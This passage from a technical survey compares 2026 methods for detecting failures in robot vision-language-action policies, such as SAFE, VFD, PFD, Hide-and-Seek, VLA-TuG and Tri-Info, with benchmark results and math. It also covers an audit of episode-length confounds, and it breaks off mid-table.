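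SAFE outperformed every other detector in three settings. Its largest lead over acceleration was with π0.5 on RoboCasa, where SAFE caught 83% of failures and acceleration caught 49%. The hidden states evidently contained information about many failures that did not disturb the denoising path. Acceleration also did poorly with GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO. Rao and colleagues attribute this to the model being severely undertrained, with a velocity field that was irregular even in normal operation.

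The real-robot tests favored the method because they used disruptions that tend to make a policy's plans less definite. While π0.5 sorted medical supplies, an operator moved objects, pulled away the target tray, put supplies in unfamiliar positions or covered a wrist camera. The tests did not include cases where the policy misread the instruction without becoming less certain.

The camera test also showed that the score can locate the problem. Rao and colleagues calculated the score separately for each arm. When the operator covered the left wrist camera, the left arm's score rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095, while the right arm's barely changed. The left arm's alarm came 1.2 seconds after the operator covered the camera, and the right arm's came after 16.5 seconds.

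In the simulated settings, the median alarm came 18 to 34 replanning steps before the end of the failed attempt. Failed attempts usually run until the time limit, so these figures don't show that the alarm preceded the failure. In the rollout with the slipping pitcher, the alarm came several replanning steps after the slip. Failures were probably also easier to catch because they lasted longer. π0.5's successful LIBERO rollouts averaged 15.5 replanning steps, while its failures ran to limits of 28, 30 or 52, which gave the running sum more time to reach the threshold. All the detectors had this advantage, so it affects the catch rates more than the comparison between detectors.

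Some false alarms came from attempts in which the robot fumbled, recovered and succeeded. These alarms count as errors because the attempts were labeled successes, but a person supervising the robot might have wanted to know about the fumble.

### Uncertainty around the chosen path

Scores that rise when there are several good options cause false alarms. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer et al., 2026) reduces this problem by applying the covariance formula late in denoising, at s = 0.9. By then the head has usually settled on one option, so the remaining variance measures only the spread around that option. In the two-target example, the variance had already fallen to 0.00015 at s = 0.75.

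The total variance of the sampled actions splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance around each path + variance between the paths' posterior means

Sampling measures the total variance, while DUAC estimates only the variance around the chosen path. DUAC avoids calculating the whole Jacobian matrix J by using random probes, which are vectors z of randomly chosen +1s and −1s. On average, zᵀJz equals the sum of J's diagonal, which is the divergence. With 40 probes, generating an action chunk and its uncertainty took 204 milliseconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 68 milliseconds for the chunk alone and 583 milliseconds for a method that samples 20 chunks.

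The two approaches usually agree, with a correlation of 0.88 between their scores for whole chunks. They differ on a task in which the robot has to put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either. The entropy of sampled chunks was much higher there than on other LIBERO-10 tasks, while DUAC's score was only slightly higher.

Ben-Ami and colleagues use the score to decide how many actions to execute before replanning, not to raise alarms. On the moka pot task, π0.5 succeeded in 75% of attempts with either method, but replanned about 15% less often with DUAC. As they moved objects further from their usual positions, the score rose steadily and success fell from 99.6% to 10.2%. This is promising for failure detection, although it compares groups of attempts, not individual ones. A low score is also ambiguous in the same way as a straight path, because the variance can be as small around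 a wrong target as around a right one.

An action head can also learn to output its own uncertainty. *SUREFlow* (Islam, Peddapalli and colleagues, 2026) trains a small flow-matching policy to predict both the velocity and the variance of its velocity error, then refines the action dimensions with high predicted variance. The paper does not test the predicted variance as a failure alarm.

### Disagreement between models

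All of these scores describe the spread of actions under one trained model. That spread is largely aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variety in the demonstrations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, and measuring it requires comparing several models trained on the same data. If the data don't determine the right action, those models should predict different actions.

In information theory, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two models both give +1 and −1 equal probability, the averaged prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference is 0. If one model is certain of +1 and the other of −1, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the difference is 1 bit.

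To calculate this for flow-matching heads, Römer and colleagues first replace it with an upper bound, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between pairs of models. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They then prove that, for two heads with velocity fields u and w,

KL = ∫ (s/(1 − s)) × E‖u(x_s, s) − w(x_s, s)‖² ds, for s from 0 to 1

where x_s follows the paths of the first head. Both heads start from the same noise, so the KL divergence is 0 at s = 0. It then grows at the rate

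E[(u − w) · (∇log p_s − ∇log q_s)]

where p_s and q_s are the two heads' densities at s. The velocity formula implies that ∇log p_s(x) = (s × u(x, s) − x)/(1 − s), and similarly for q_s and w. The difference between the gradients is therefore s/(1 − s) times u − w, which gives the squared term. The result contains only velocities, so the costly divergence of the field has dropped out.

In practice, one model generates the chunk as usual, and the other computes its own velocity at the same intermediate points. The score, velocity-field disagreement (VFD), is the weighted sum of the squared differences between the two velocities. The table shows VFD for the worked example, with four steps from x0 = 0.5.

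| What the two models learned | Acceleration in each model | VFD |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned only +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both learned +1 and −1, equally likely | 3.1 | 0 |
| One learned only +1, the other only −1 | 0 | 52.6 |

VFD correctly ignores a choice between two good handles and detects disagreement between two confident models, but it is 0 when both models have learned the same wrong action.

Training a large VLA several times from scratch would take a great deal of compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained model twice, with the data in a different order each time. They then tested whether VFD on a task's starting images predicts the policy's success rate on that task. Across the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, the rank correlation between low uncertainty and high success was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, a world-action model. The best of six other scores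 reached 0.62, 0.48 and 0.27.

These correlations show that VFD can identify difficult tasks, but they don't show that it can predict which attempts will fail. The test also made it easier for a measure of missing data to do well, because the amount of training data differed a lot between tasks. The initial training included only three of the ten tasks, and the models received a few more demonstrations in each round.

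For failure detection, Römer and colleagues calculated VFD at every replanning step and set the threshold using only successful attempts. The table shows balanced accuracy. LogpZO trains a separate flow model to recognize unusual observation features, and the novelty score comes from FIPER.

| Detector | PushT | LIBERO-Plus | Real robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 64% | 79% | 73% | 72% |
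| LogpZO | 53% | 68% | 70% | 64% |
| Novelty | 50% | 67% | 69% | 62% |
| ACE | 55% | 75% | 54% | 61% |
| STAC | 55% | 70% | 43% | 56% |

VFD beats the novelty detectors mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On LIBERO-Plus, logpZO caught 99% of failures but raised an alarm in 63% of successes, while VFD caught 92% of failures and raised an alarm in 34% of successes. Unfamiliar images alone are a poor warning sign because the policy often succeeds despite them. VFD's false alarm rate is still far above the 10% target, because Römer and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested it on altered ones.

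On the real robot, VFD caught 60% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successes, but results differed between tasks. It caught 86% of failures at placing a bowl on a plate but only 30% at putting a Lego brick in a drawer. In PushT, where the test conditions matched training, it caught 38%. A measure of missing data should do worse when something other than unfamiliar conditions causes the failure.

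VFD's alarms also tended to come later. Römer and colleagues report a second accuracy measure that gives more credit for early detection. On this measure, VFD averages 0.60 and logpZO averages 0.59, so VFD's lead shrinks from eight points to about one.

The amount of computation the detector adds depends on how many models and denoising points it uses. SmolVLA takes 170 milliseconds to produce an action chunk on an RTX 5090. The table shows how much time the detector adds and its balanced accuracy on the real-robot attempts.

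| Version of VFD | Balanced accuracy | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, four denoising points, eight chunks | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two models, four points, eight chunks | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two models, one point, eight chunks | 72% | 49 ms |
| Two models, one point, one chunk | 70% | 32 ms |
| One model and a randomly altered copy, one point, one chunk | 68% | 29 ms |

The default version, with two models and four points, makes each replanning step about 1.5 times as long. The fastest version with two models adds 19% to the step's duration but lowers accuracy by three points. Developers also have to train and store the second model.

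### Disagreement from altered weights

The last version in the table avoids training a second model by adding random noise to the weights of the first. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, develop this idea into a detector called PFD (perturbation-based failure detection). It changes a weight matrix W with d inputs to

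W + (σ/√d) × A × Bᵀ

where A and B are random matrices with only 64 columns each, and σ sets the strength of the change. This keeps the alterations small to store. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, A and B have about 262,000 entries in total, compared with 4.2 million for a full matrix of changes.

PFD compares the original model with four altered copies. Each copy keeps the same alteration for the whole attempt. All five models start from the same noise, so their action chunks differ only because their weights differ. The failure score is the variance across the five chunks, averaged over recent replanning steps. The robot always executes the original model's chunk.

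Lee and Har tested π0.5 on 6,000 rollouts from LIBERO-PRO, which changes object positions, surroundings or object appearance in the four LIBERO suites. The most direct comparison for PFD is sampling, which keeps the weights fixed and varies the noise. PFD had a higher AUROC than sampling in all 12 combinations of suite and change, averaging 0.866 compared with 0.814. This supports the idea that varying the weights provides information that varying the noise does not.

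PFD's advantage over other uses of the same samples is smaller. ACE had an average AUROC of 0.843 and beat PFD in six of the 12 combinations. PFD's lowest AUROC was 0.640, when objects in the Object suite changed position, but sampling scored only 0.484 in the same setting. All of these AUROCs use the highest score reached during a rollout, so rollout length may inflate the results for every method.

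On a real robot, Lee and Har trained π0.5 to put a green cup in a box and tested it with a black one. Across 30 successes and 20 failures, PFD had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for sampling and 0.716 for ACE. A novelty detector did best, at 0.948. Unfamiliar features may be a more reliable sign of failure when there is only one task and one kind of change than across many tasks.

PFD needs no training, but its strength σ must be tuned. The best value for π0.5 was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real robot, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose these values by comparing AUROCs, which requires labeled failures, including ten on the real robot. Fewer altered copies work almost as well, and a single copy gave an average AUROC of 0.852 in simulation. The method also works for OpenVLA-OFT, which has no noise to resample. Its AUROC was 0.958 on ordinary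 LIBERO-10 tasks, using the strength that performed best on those tasks.

### Ideal fields and learned fields

The results about straight paths and covariance apply to a velocity field that exactly fits the distribution of demonstrated actions for the current observation. For an observation unlike the training data, there may be no demonstrated actions to fit. The network still outputs velocities, but the theory does not determine what they will be. They could point steadily to a memorized action or form an erratic path.

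Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their covariance formula describes variety in the actions, and they present the irregular paths they saw in unfamiliar conditions as an empirical finding, not a consequence of their theorems. Part of the evidence comes from a toy model with two-dimensional actions, trained on six observations and tested on three others. The spread of its finished actions was 0.08 for an observation with one target, 0.75 for one with two targets and 0.44 for an unfamiliar one. But of the three unfamiliar observations, they chose to display the one with the most sharply curved paths.

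A learned field can break rules that an ideal one must follow. For example, a variance can't be negative, but the covariance formula can give a negative value when a network's derivatives are wrong. Such values can't be read as amounts of uncertainty, but Rao and colleagues suggest using them as a sign of errors in the learned field.

The KL formula also holds for two ideal fields, and using it to measure missing knowledge requires assuming that two fine-tuned copies represent the whole range of models that fit the data, and that they disagree where data are missing. The copies start from the same pretrained model, so they could share its mistakes. Random changes to the weights are an even rougher substitute, because nothing ensures that the altered models fit the training data equally well. The evidence for using VFD and PFD as failure detectors therefore comes more from their test results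 than from the theorem.

### Errors in the vision-language backbone

A flow-matching head receives the instruction and images only through the backbone's features. If the instruction names the red mug but the backbone produces the features it normally produces for the blue one, denoising acceleration, sampled spread and DUAC's variance all have the same values as in a correct attempt at the blue mug. No threshold on these scores could separate the two cases, which is consistent with the low score in the wrong-burner episode.

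These scores can still respond to some problems in the backbone. If a covered camera or an odd scene produces vague or unusual features, the head's output can become more variable, as it did for the arm with the covered wrist camera. The scores cannot detect errors in which the features are clear but wrong.

VFD and PFD can do better in principle because they also vary the backbone. If two backbones represent the scene differently, their action heads will produce different chunks even if each head is confident. Römer and colleagues tested where the variation matters by adding noise to different parts of SmolVLA. Adding noise only to the action head gave a balanced accuracy of at most 62% on the real-robot attempts, while adding it to the backbone as well gave 66% to 68%. The difference is modest and based on 152 attempts, but it suggests that some of the useful disagreement arises in the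 backbone.

PFD alters only the backbone of π0.5, so its better performance than sampling supports the same conclusion. Lee and Har also show an attempt in which π0.5 picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training, although the plate had moved. PFD raised an alarm before the robot put the bowl down. Memorized movements like this can look confident, but this is one selected example.

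There is less evidence on language. Römer and colleagues reworded the LIBERO-10 instructions in increasingly unusual ways, from "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". The new wordings kept the original meaning, so the experiment tested unfamiliar phrasing. VFD rose as success fell, more consistently than the other scores. Two scores based on the backbone's next-word probabilities were of little use. Their correlations with SmolVLA's success across tasks were 0.10 and −0.04.

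A harder test would use instructions that lead the policy to perform the wrong task smoothly, as when π0.5 carried out a task from its training. Römer and colleagues excluded altered instructions from their failure-detection test because SmolVLA succeeded in only 6% of those attempts, and Lee and Har changed only the scene. If all copies of the model ignore the instruction in the same way, their action chunks will agree, and both VFD and PFD will stay low.

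## Detectors trained on hidden states from successful and failed attempts

A detector trained on labeled attempts could catch the clear but wrong plans that scores from the action head miss. If the policy's hidden states differ consistently between successful and failed attempts, a small network can learn the difference, even when the robot moves confidently in both.

### Which hidden states SAFE uses

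The main test of this idea is *SAFE*, which takes its input from the policy's final layer. That layer produces many vectors for each prediction, and SAFE reduces them to one. OpenVLA and π0-FAST compute a vector for each token they generate, and SAFE uses the first, the last or the average. π0 computes a vector for every action in the chunk at every denoising step, which makes 500 vectors for 50 actions and ten steps. SAFE keeps the first, the last or both along the action dimension, and does the same along the step dimension. For each policy, it uses the option that works best on new attempts at the training tasks.

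The first evidence for detecting failure from hidden states is the plot that includes the dropped-pot rollout. *SAFE* made it by applying t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar vectors close together on a flat map, to π0-FAST's hidden states on LIBERO-10. Once an attempt was failing, its states gathered in one region of the map, whatever the task. The paper calls this region the "failure zone". t-SNE received no outcome labels, so the grouping comes from the hidden states themselves.

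The map is limited evidence that hidden states encode failure. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its commands usually become unstable and the arm swings into an odd position outside the camera's view. Any network that encodes the arm's position would group those moments together, even if it didn't represent failure itself. OpenVLA tends to freeze instead, and its failures form many small clusters. On a real Franka arm, π0-FAST's successes and failures were not clearly separated. A two-dimensional map can also hide real differences, because it discards most of the information in a long vector. Measuring how much the hidden states reveal about failure requires testing predictions on new attempts.

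### Two small detectors

SAFE has two versions. SAFE-MLP passes each step's vector e_k through a two-layer network g and adds up the results:

s_t = Σ σ(g(e_k)), for k from 1 to t

The loss is the sum of t − s_t over all steps for a failed rollout, and the sum of s_t for a successful one. Training therefore pushes each step's output towards 1 in failures and towards 0 in successes. If the outputs are 0.8 throughout a failed attempt and 0.1 throughout a successful one, the scores after 20 steps are 16 and 2.

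SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its loss at each step is the cross-entropy

−[y log s_t + (1 − y) log(1 − s_t)]

where y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one. Both versions train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each prediction.

### Results on held-out tasks

On LIBERO-10, *SAFE* trains the detectors on seven tasks and tests them on the other three. It also uses SimplerEnv, where a reimplementation of π0 controls two simulated robots. For each robot, the detectors are trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth. The table gives AUROC on held-out tasks, averaged over three random splits. The distance scores measure how much closer the current hidden state is to stored states from failures than to those from successes.

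| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.54 |
| Least likely token | 0.54 | 0.69 | not applicable | not applicable | 0.62 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| STAC, ten samples | not applicable | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
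| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Cosine distance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

SAFE-MLP averages 0.78, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for the token scores. The token averages cover only two policies, on which SAFE-MLP averages 0.77. Much of this gap could come from training on labeled failures, which the token scores don't use. A network that Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained on OpenVLA's token probabilities also reached 0.73 on held-out LIBERO-10 tasks. The splits differed, so the match is only approximate, but it gives reason to doubt that OpenVLA's hidden states hold much more usable information than its full set of token probabilities.

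Simpler scores match or beat SAFE in some tests. Cosine distance and STAC do slightly better than SAFE for π0-FAST, and Mahalanobis distance and sampled variance do slightly better than SAFE-MLP for π0 on LIBERO-10. SAFE's lead in the average comes from OpenVLA and SimplerEnv. Differences of a point or two mean little, since SAFE-MLP's result for π0 on LIBERO-10 had a standard deviation of 0.12 across splits. Unlike VLA-FAIL's feature distance, the cosine and Mahalanobis distances use stored failures as well as successes, so their results also support the claim that hidden states differ between failures and successes. Sampling ten actions made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

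The real-robot results are much weaker. π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks on the Franka arm, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. SAFE-MLP had an AUROC of 0.87 on the ten training tasks but only 0.64 on the three held-out tasks, compared with 0.60 for plain Euclidean distance and 0.59 for SAFE-LSTM. Much of what the detector learned was evidently specific to the training tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the robot fails in more varied ways on these tasks than on the simulated ones. Detection is also harder because some failed attempts looked fine to human annotators until time ran out.

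On LIBERO, SAFE-MLP raised an alarm for about 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. Nothing had gone wrong by then, so these alarms must reflect the task or the starting scene, such as an awkward layout. They could be useful for predicting difficulty, but they don't show that the hidden states encode a mistake in progress.

### The labeling problem

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE labels the good grasp a failure, even though it would label the same grasp a success in a successful attempt. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to mark when each failed LIBERO-10 rollout went wrong. On average, this happened 40% of the way through for OpenVLA and 48% for π0, so almost half of the "failure" labels fell on steps before anything had gone wrong.

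SAFE-MLP's loss gives these doubtful labels extra weight. Each step's output is part of every later total, so the loss for a failed rollout of T steps can be rewritten as

Σ (T − k + 1) × (1 − σ(g(e_k))), for k from 1 to T

In a 40-step rollout, the first step counts 40 times as much as the last.

Whether such labels are wrong depends on what the detector is for. Suppose 100 attempts pass through the same good grasp and 40 of them later fail. A detector that forecasts the outcome should give a failure probability of 0.4 at the grasp, and ordinary cross-entropy training on final outcomes leads to that value. A detector that recognizes errors should give a score near 0, because nothing has gone wrong yet. SAFE-MLP's loss does not reliably lead to either answer, because it is linear in each output. The best output for a given state is therefore always 0 or 1, depending on whether the failure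 rate from that state is above some cutoff.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Park and colleagues avoid labeling individual steps. They assume that every failed rollout contains at least one step that looks worse than anything in a successful rollout. Training takes pairs of rollouts, one failed and one successful. If p is the highest score in the failed rollout and q the highest in the successful one, the first part of the loss is

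max(0, m − p + q)

where m is the gap that training aims for. The second part estimates when the failure began, by finding the largest jump in score from one step to the next. If b is the average score before the jump and a the average from the jump onwards, it is

max(0, n − a + b)

where n is another target gap.

For example, suppose the failed rollout has scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, and the successful one has scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. With m = 1, the first part is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and training raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3. The largest jump is at the fourth step, where a = 0.75 and b = 0.13. With n = 0.5, the second part is 0 because the gap of 0.62 exceeds n. Training uses only the first part for the first 50 passes through the data, since the jumps mean little early in training.

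The Hide-and-Seek detector is a recurrent network, like SAFE-LSTM. The table shows balanced accuracy on held-out tasks, with thresholds chosen to produce false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful attempts. VLABench is a simulated benchmark of varied manipulation tasks. The last two rows come from a real xArm 6 robot.

| Policy and tasks | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | SAFE-LSTM | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
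| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real cube tasks | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| π0.5, real kitchen tasks | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Hide-and-Seek beats SAFE-MLP by 6 to 12 points in every setting, although cosine distance comes within a point of Hide-and-Seek on VLABench. Failed LIBERO rollouts are longer than successful ones, which may have helped all the detectors there.

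To isolate the effect of labeling, Park and colleagues trained a version of Hide-and-Seek with the rollout's label on every step. Balanced accuracy fell by 19 points for both OpenVLA and π0, averaged over training and held-out tasks. This drop overstates Hide-and-Seek's advantage over SAFE, because the relabeled network scores about 0.65 for OpenVLA, while SAFE-MLP, which also labels every step, averages 0.80. Most of Hide-and-Seek's performance comes from the part of the loss that compares the highest scores. That part alone gives 0.825 for OpenVLA and 0.856 for π0, and adding the second part raises these to 0.843 and 0.888.

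On average, the largest jump in score came within 2% of a rollout's length of the onset that GPT-5.2 marked, but the two could still differ in individual rollouts. The marks are also approximate. Four human raters agreed with 91% of them, but each rater saw the mark before judging it. On held-out tasks, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the marked onset, by an average of 2% of the rollout for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. SAFE-MLP's alarms came after it, by 27% for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. These averages cover only the failures that each detector caught, and they can combine early alarms with late ones.

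Park and colleagues also used the failure score to choose among sampled action chunks. Executing the chunk with the lowest score raised π0's success rate on LIBERO-10 from 83.4% to 87.4%.

### Training on the steps before a failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, focus on early warning and count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time the mistake becomes apparent. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses hidden states from the vision-language backbone instead of the action head. At each replanning step, it separately averages the states for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, and joins the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. A recurrent network then outputs a failure score and a predicted failure type.

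Podolinsky and colleagues collected 3,180 simulated episodes to train and test VLA-TuG, including about 1,540 failures. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 produced 1,000 of the episodes on LIBERO-10, with the camera view partly blocked in half of them. GR00T produced the other 2,180 on 218 tasks in LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash watched the videos and labeled the time and type of each failure, for under $50 in total. On LIBERO-X, the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of failures and chose the wrong destination in 12%. The dataset therefore contains many of the mistakes that a policy can make smoothly, but an overall detection score doesn't measure whether VLA-TuG catches them as often as it catches dropped objects.

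They compared four ways of labeling the steps of a failed rollout. The scores below are for GR00T on LIBERO-X and give the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised alarms at random on the first step would score 20%. The held-out tasks are new tasks of a familiar type, new combinations of familiar elements, or tasks that need a skill absent from training, such as pushing a button.

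| Early steps | Last 2.4 seconds before failure | Steps after failure | New tasks | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| failure | failure | left out | 40% | 47% | 39% |
| success | failure | left out | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| failure | failure | failure | 38% | 31% | 22% |
| success | failure | failure | 31% | 25% | 17% |

VLA-TuG uses the labels in the top row, and SAFE uses those in the third. Leaving out the steps after the failure helps a great deal when the skill is new. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that those steps teach a network to recognize an attempt that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, where there were far fewer failures to learn from, the choice of labels made no clear difference.

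These results seem to contradict Hide-and-Seek, since the best labels mark even the earliest, normal-looking steps as failures, but the two tests measure different abilities. Park and colleagues accept an alarm at any point in a failed rollout, so a detector can do well by learning what a failure looks like. When only timely alarms count, a detector needs whatever hints the early steps contain, such as a reach towards the wrong object, and labeling those steps as successes trains it to ignore them. The labeling problem therefore has no single solution that works for both recognizing failures and warning of them early.

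The next table compares VLA-TuG with other detectors on held-out tasks, using the same measure.

| Policy and held-out tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 48% | 35% | 40% | 40% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-10 | 47% | 51% | 39% | 29% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40% | 40% | 42% | 31% |
| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47% | 41% | 46% | 22% |
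| GR00T, LIBERO-X, new skills | 39% | 30% | 24% | 16% |
| GR00T, real robot | 26% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

VLA-TuG clearly outperforms the other detectors on new skills and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. Elsewhere, at least one version of SAFE does about as well or better. On the real robot, no detector does much better than random alarms, and SAFE-LSTM overtakes VLA-TuG if the marked failure times are moved one second later. ActProbe beat SAFE in its developers' own tests, but a reimplementation scored only 14% to 30% in this comparison.

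Unfamiliar hidden states, like unfamiliar images, do not necessarily mean failure, and simple distance measures transfer badly to new skills. In the new-skill experiments on LIBERO-X, Mahalanobis distance scored 71% on new attempts at familiar tasks, ahead of VLA-TuG's 68%, but only 16% when the skill was new.

VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure better than chance, but it is often wrong. After rare types were merged to leave seven groups, its average accuracy across groups was 20% to 26% for failures on held-out LIBERO-X tasks, compared with 14% by chance. The correct group was among its top three predictions 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 43% by chance. On a held-out real-robot task with five groups, its top prediction was correct 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

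### Limits on both kinds of error

Most detectors use a threshold chosen only to limit false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues set one target for false alarms and another for failures caught in time. For each candidate threshold, they count the false alarms among calibration successes and the late or missed alarms among calibration failures. They then calculate how likely counts this low would be if the true error rates just missed the targets. The procedure accepts a threshold if both probabilities are small enough, and returns no threshold if none passes.

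The procedure found a threshold in 7 of 14 runs on LIBERO-X when the targets were at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time. All seven thresholds met both targets on new attempts at familiar tasks. On held-out tasks, which the statistical guarantee does not cover, five met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target. A standard conformal threshold met the false-alarm target on held-out tasks in only 3 of 14 runs.

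That comparison favors the new procedure because it leaves out the runs where no threshold passed. The procedure's thresholds are also stricter, with false alarms in 10% of successes on familiar tasks, compared with 19% for the conformal threshold. This lower starting rate left more room for an increase on new tasks. The procedure also needs a lot of labeled data. Each run used 158 to 209 calibration episodes in addition to the training set, and the real-robot experiment had too few successes for a useful result.

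### Detectors for a different policy

A detector trained on one policy's hidden states generally won't work on another's, because the two networks can learn to encode the same information in different units. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved detectors from π0 to π0.5 on LIBERO in *Tri-Info*, SAFE's balanced accuracy fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

Tri-Info replaces the hidden states with three statistics that have the same meaning for every policy. It takes one vector for the robot's state and one for its action at each step, and computes the statistics over a sliding window of recent steps:

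- Action entropy, H(A_t), measures how varied the actions are.
- The mutual information between successive actions, I(A_t; A_{t+1}), measures how well one action predicts the next.
- The mutual information between an action and the change in state around it, I(S_t, S_{t+1}; A_t), measures how closely the actions are tied to what the robot observes.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For successive actions, it is H(A_{t+1}) − H(A_{t+1} | A_t). Suppose a robot can only move left or right. If it alternates between them, its action entropy is 1 bit and each action determines the next, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. If it moves at random, with both directions equally likely, the entropy is still 1 bit but the mutual information is 0. If it repeats one command, the entropy and the mutual information are both 0.

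Each type of failure should therefore change the statistics differently. Yang and colleagues examined three types of failure, with 20 examples of each. In all three types, successive actions became less predictable from one another. Action entropy fell when the robot froze and rose when it drifted off erratically. When the robot carried on as if it were holding an object it had never grasped, its actions became less closely tied to changes in state. However, the analysis aligned the failures at the moment Tri-Info raised its alarm, and the alarm depends on these statistics, so some change at that moment is inevitable.

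Tri-Info trains three small recurrent networks, one for each statistic, and averages their failure scores. Like SAFE, it labels every training step with the rollout's outcome. When training and test rollouts came from the same policy and environment, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.83, compared with 0.82 for SAFE. The table shows the results when the policy or environment differed between training and test. ACT is a smaller policy without a language-model backbone, and the third column is a version of STAC with a trained recurrent network.

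| Change from training to test | Tri-Info | STAC with trained network | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5, both on LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LIBERO to a real robot moving a block | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| π0.5 on LIBERO to ACT on a real robot placing a cup | 0.82 | 0.76 | not applicable |

Tri-Info needs some rollouts from the new policy, but no labeled failures. The statistics are hard to estimate from long vectors, so a separate network first compresses the vectors. That network must be retrained for each combination of policy and environment.

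Yang and colleagues replaced the detector's hidden-state inputs with the executed actions and the robot's own position readings, which are available without access to the model. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.88 on familiar policies and environments but fell from 0.87 to 0.79 on new ones.

### How many failures training takes

The number of labeled failures varies widely between these experiments. The approximate counts below cover only the training data and are calculated from each study's success rates and data splits.

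| Detector and test | Labeled failures from the tested policy | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP, π0 on LIBERO-10 | 30 | three tasks | AUROC 0.73 |
| SAFE-MLP, OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 | 100 | three tasks | AUROC 0.73 |
| Hide-and-Seek, π0.5 on real cube tasks | 30 | one task | balanced accuracy 0.91 |
| VLA-TuG, GR00T on LIBERO-X | 650 | 43 tasks | 40% caught in time |
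| Tri-Info, π0 to π0.5 on LIBERO | 0 | the policy | balanced accuracy 0.90 |

The measures differ, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors. A few dozen failures are evidently enough to train one when the new task resembles the old ones. The real cube experiment had four tasks, including putting a yellow cube in a container and putting a green cube in it, so a detector tested on one of those may already have trained on the other. The Franka experiment in *SAFE* had 300 failures across its ten training tasks, yet AUROC was only 0.64 on the other three, because training on tasks like closing drawers and stacking blocks helps less with detecting failures in unfolding a cloth.

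## Audits: do detectors foresee failure or only notice a long episode?

Failed rollouts usually run to the time limit, while successful ones stop early. A detector that only counted steps would therefore give almost every failure a higher score than any success, and would have a high AUROC without any information about how the attempt was going. Several 2026 studies measured how much of a detector's apparent skill this episode-length confound can explain.

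### How episode length reveals the outcome

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT for 500 episodes on LIBERO-Spatial. Successful episodes took a median of 13 replanning steps and failed ones took 28. The number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000.

They also scored four detectors on these episodes. Three measure how much the policy's action chunks vary when the wording of the instruction, the camera image, or the network's internal activations change. The fourth measures how smoothly each chunk continues from the previous one. The robot always carried out its ordinary action, so all four detectors worked from identical rollouts.

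| Detector | AUROC, whole rollout | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
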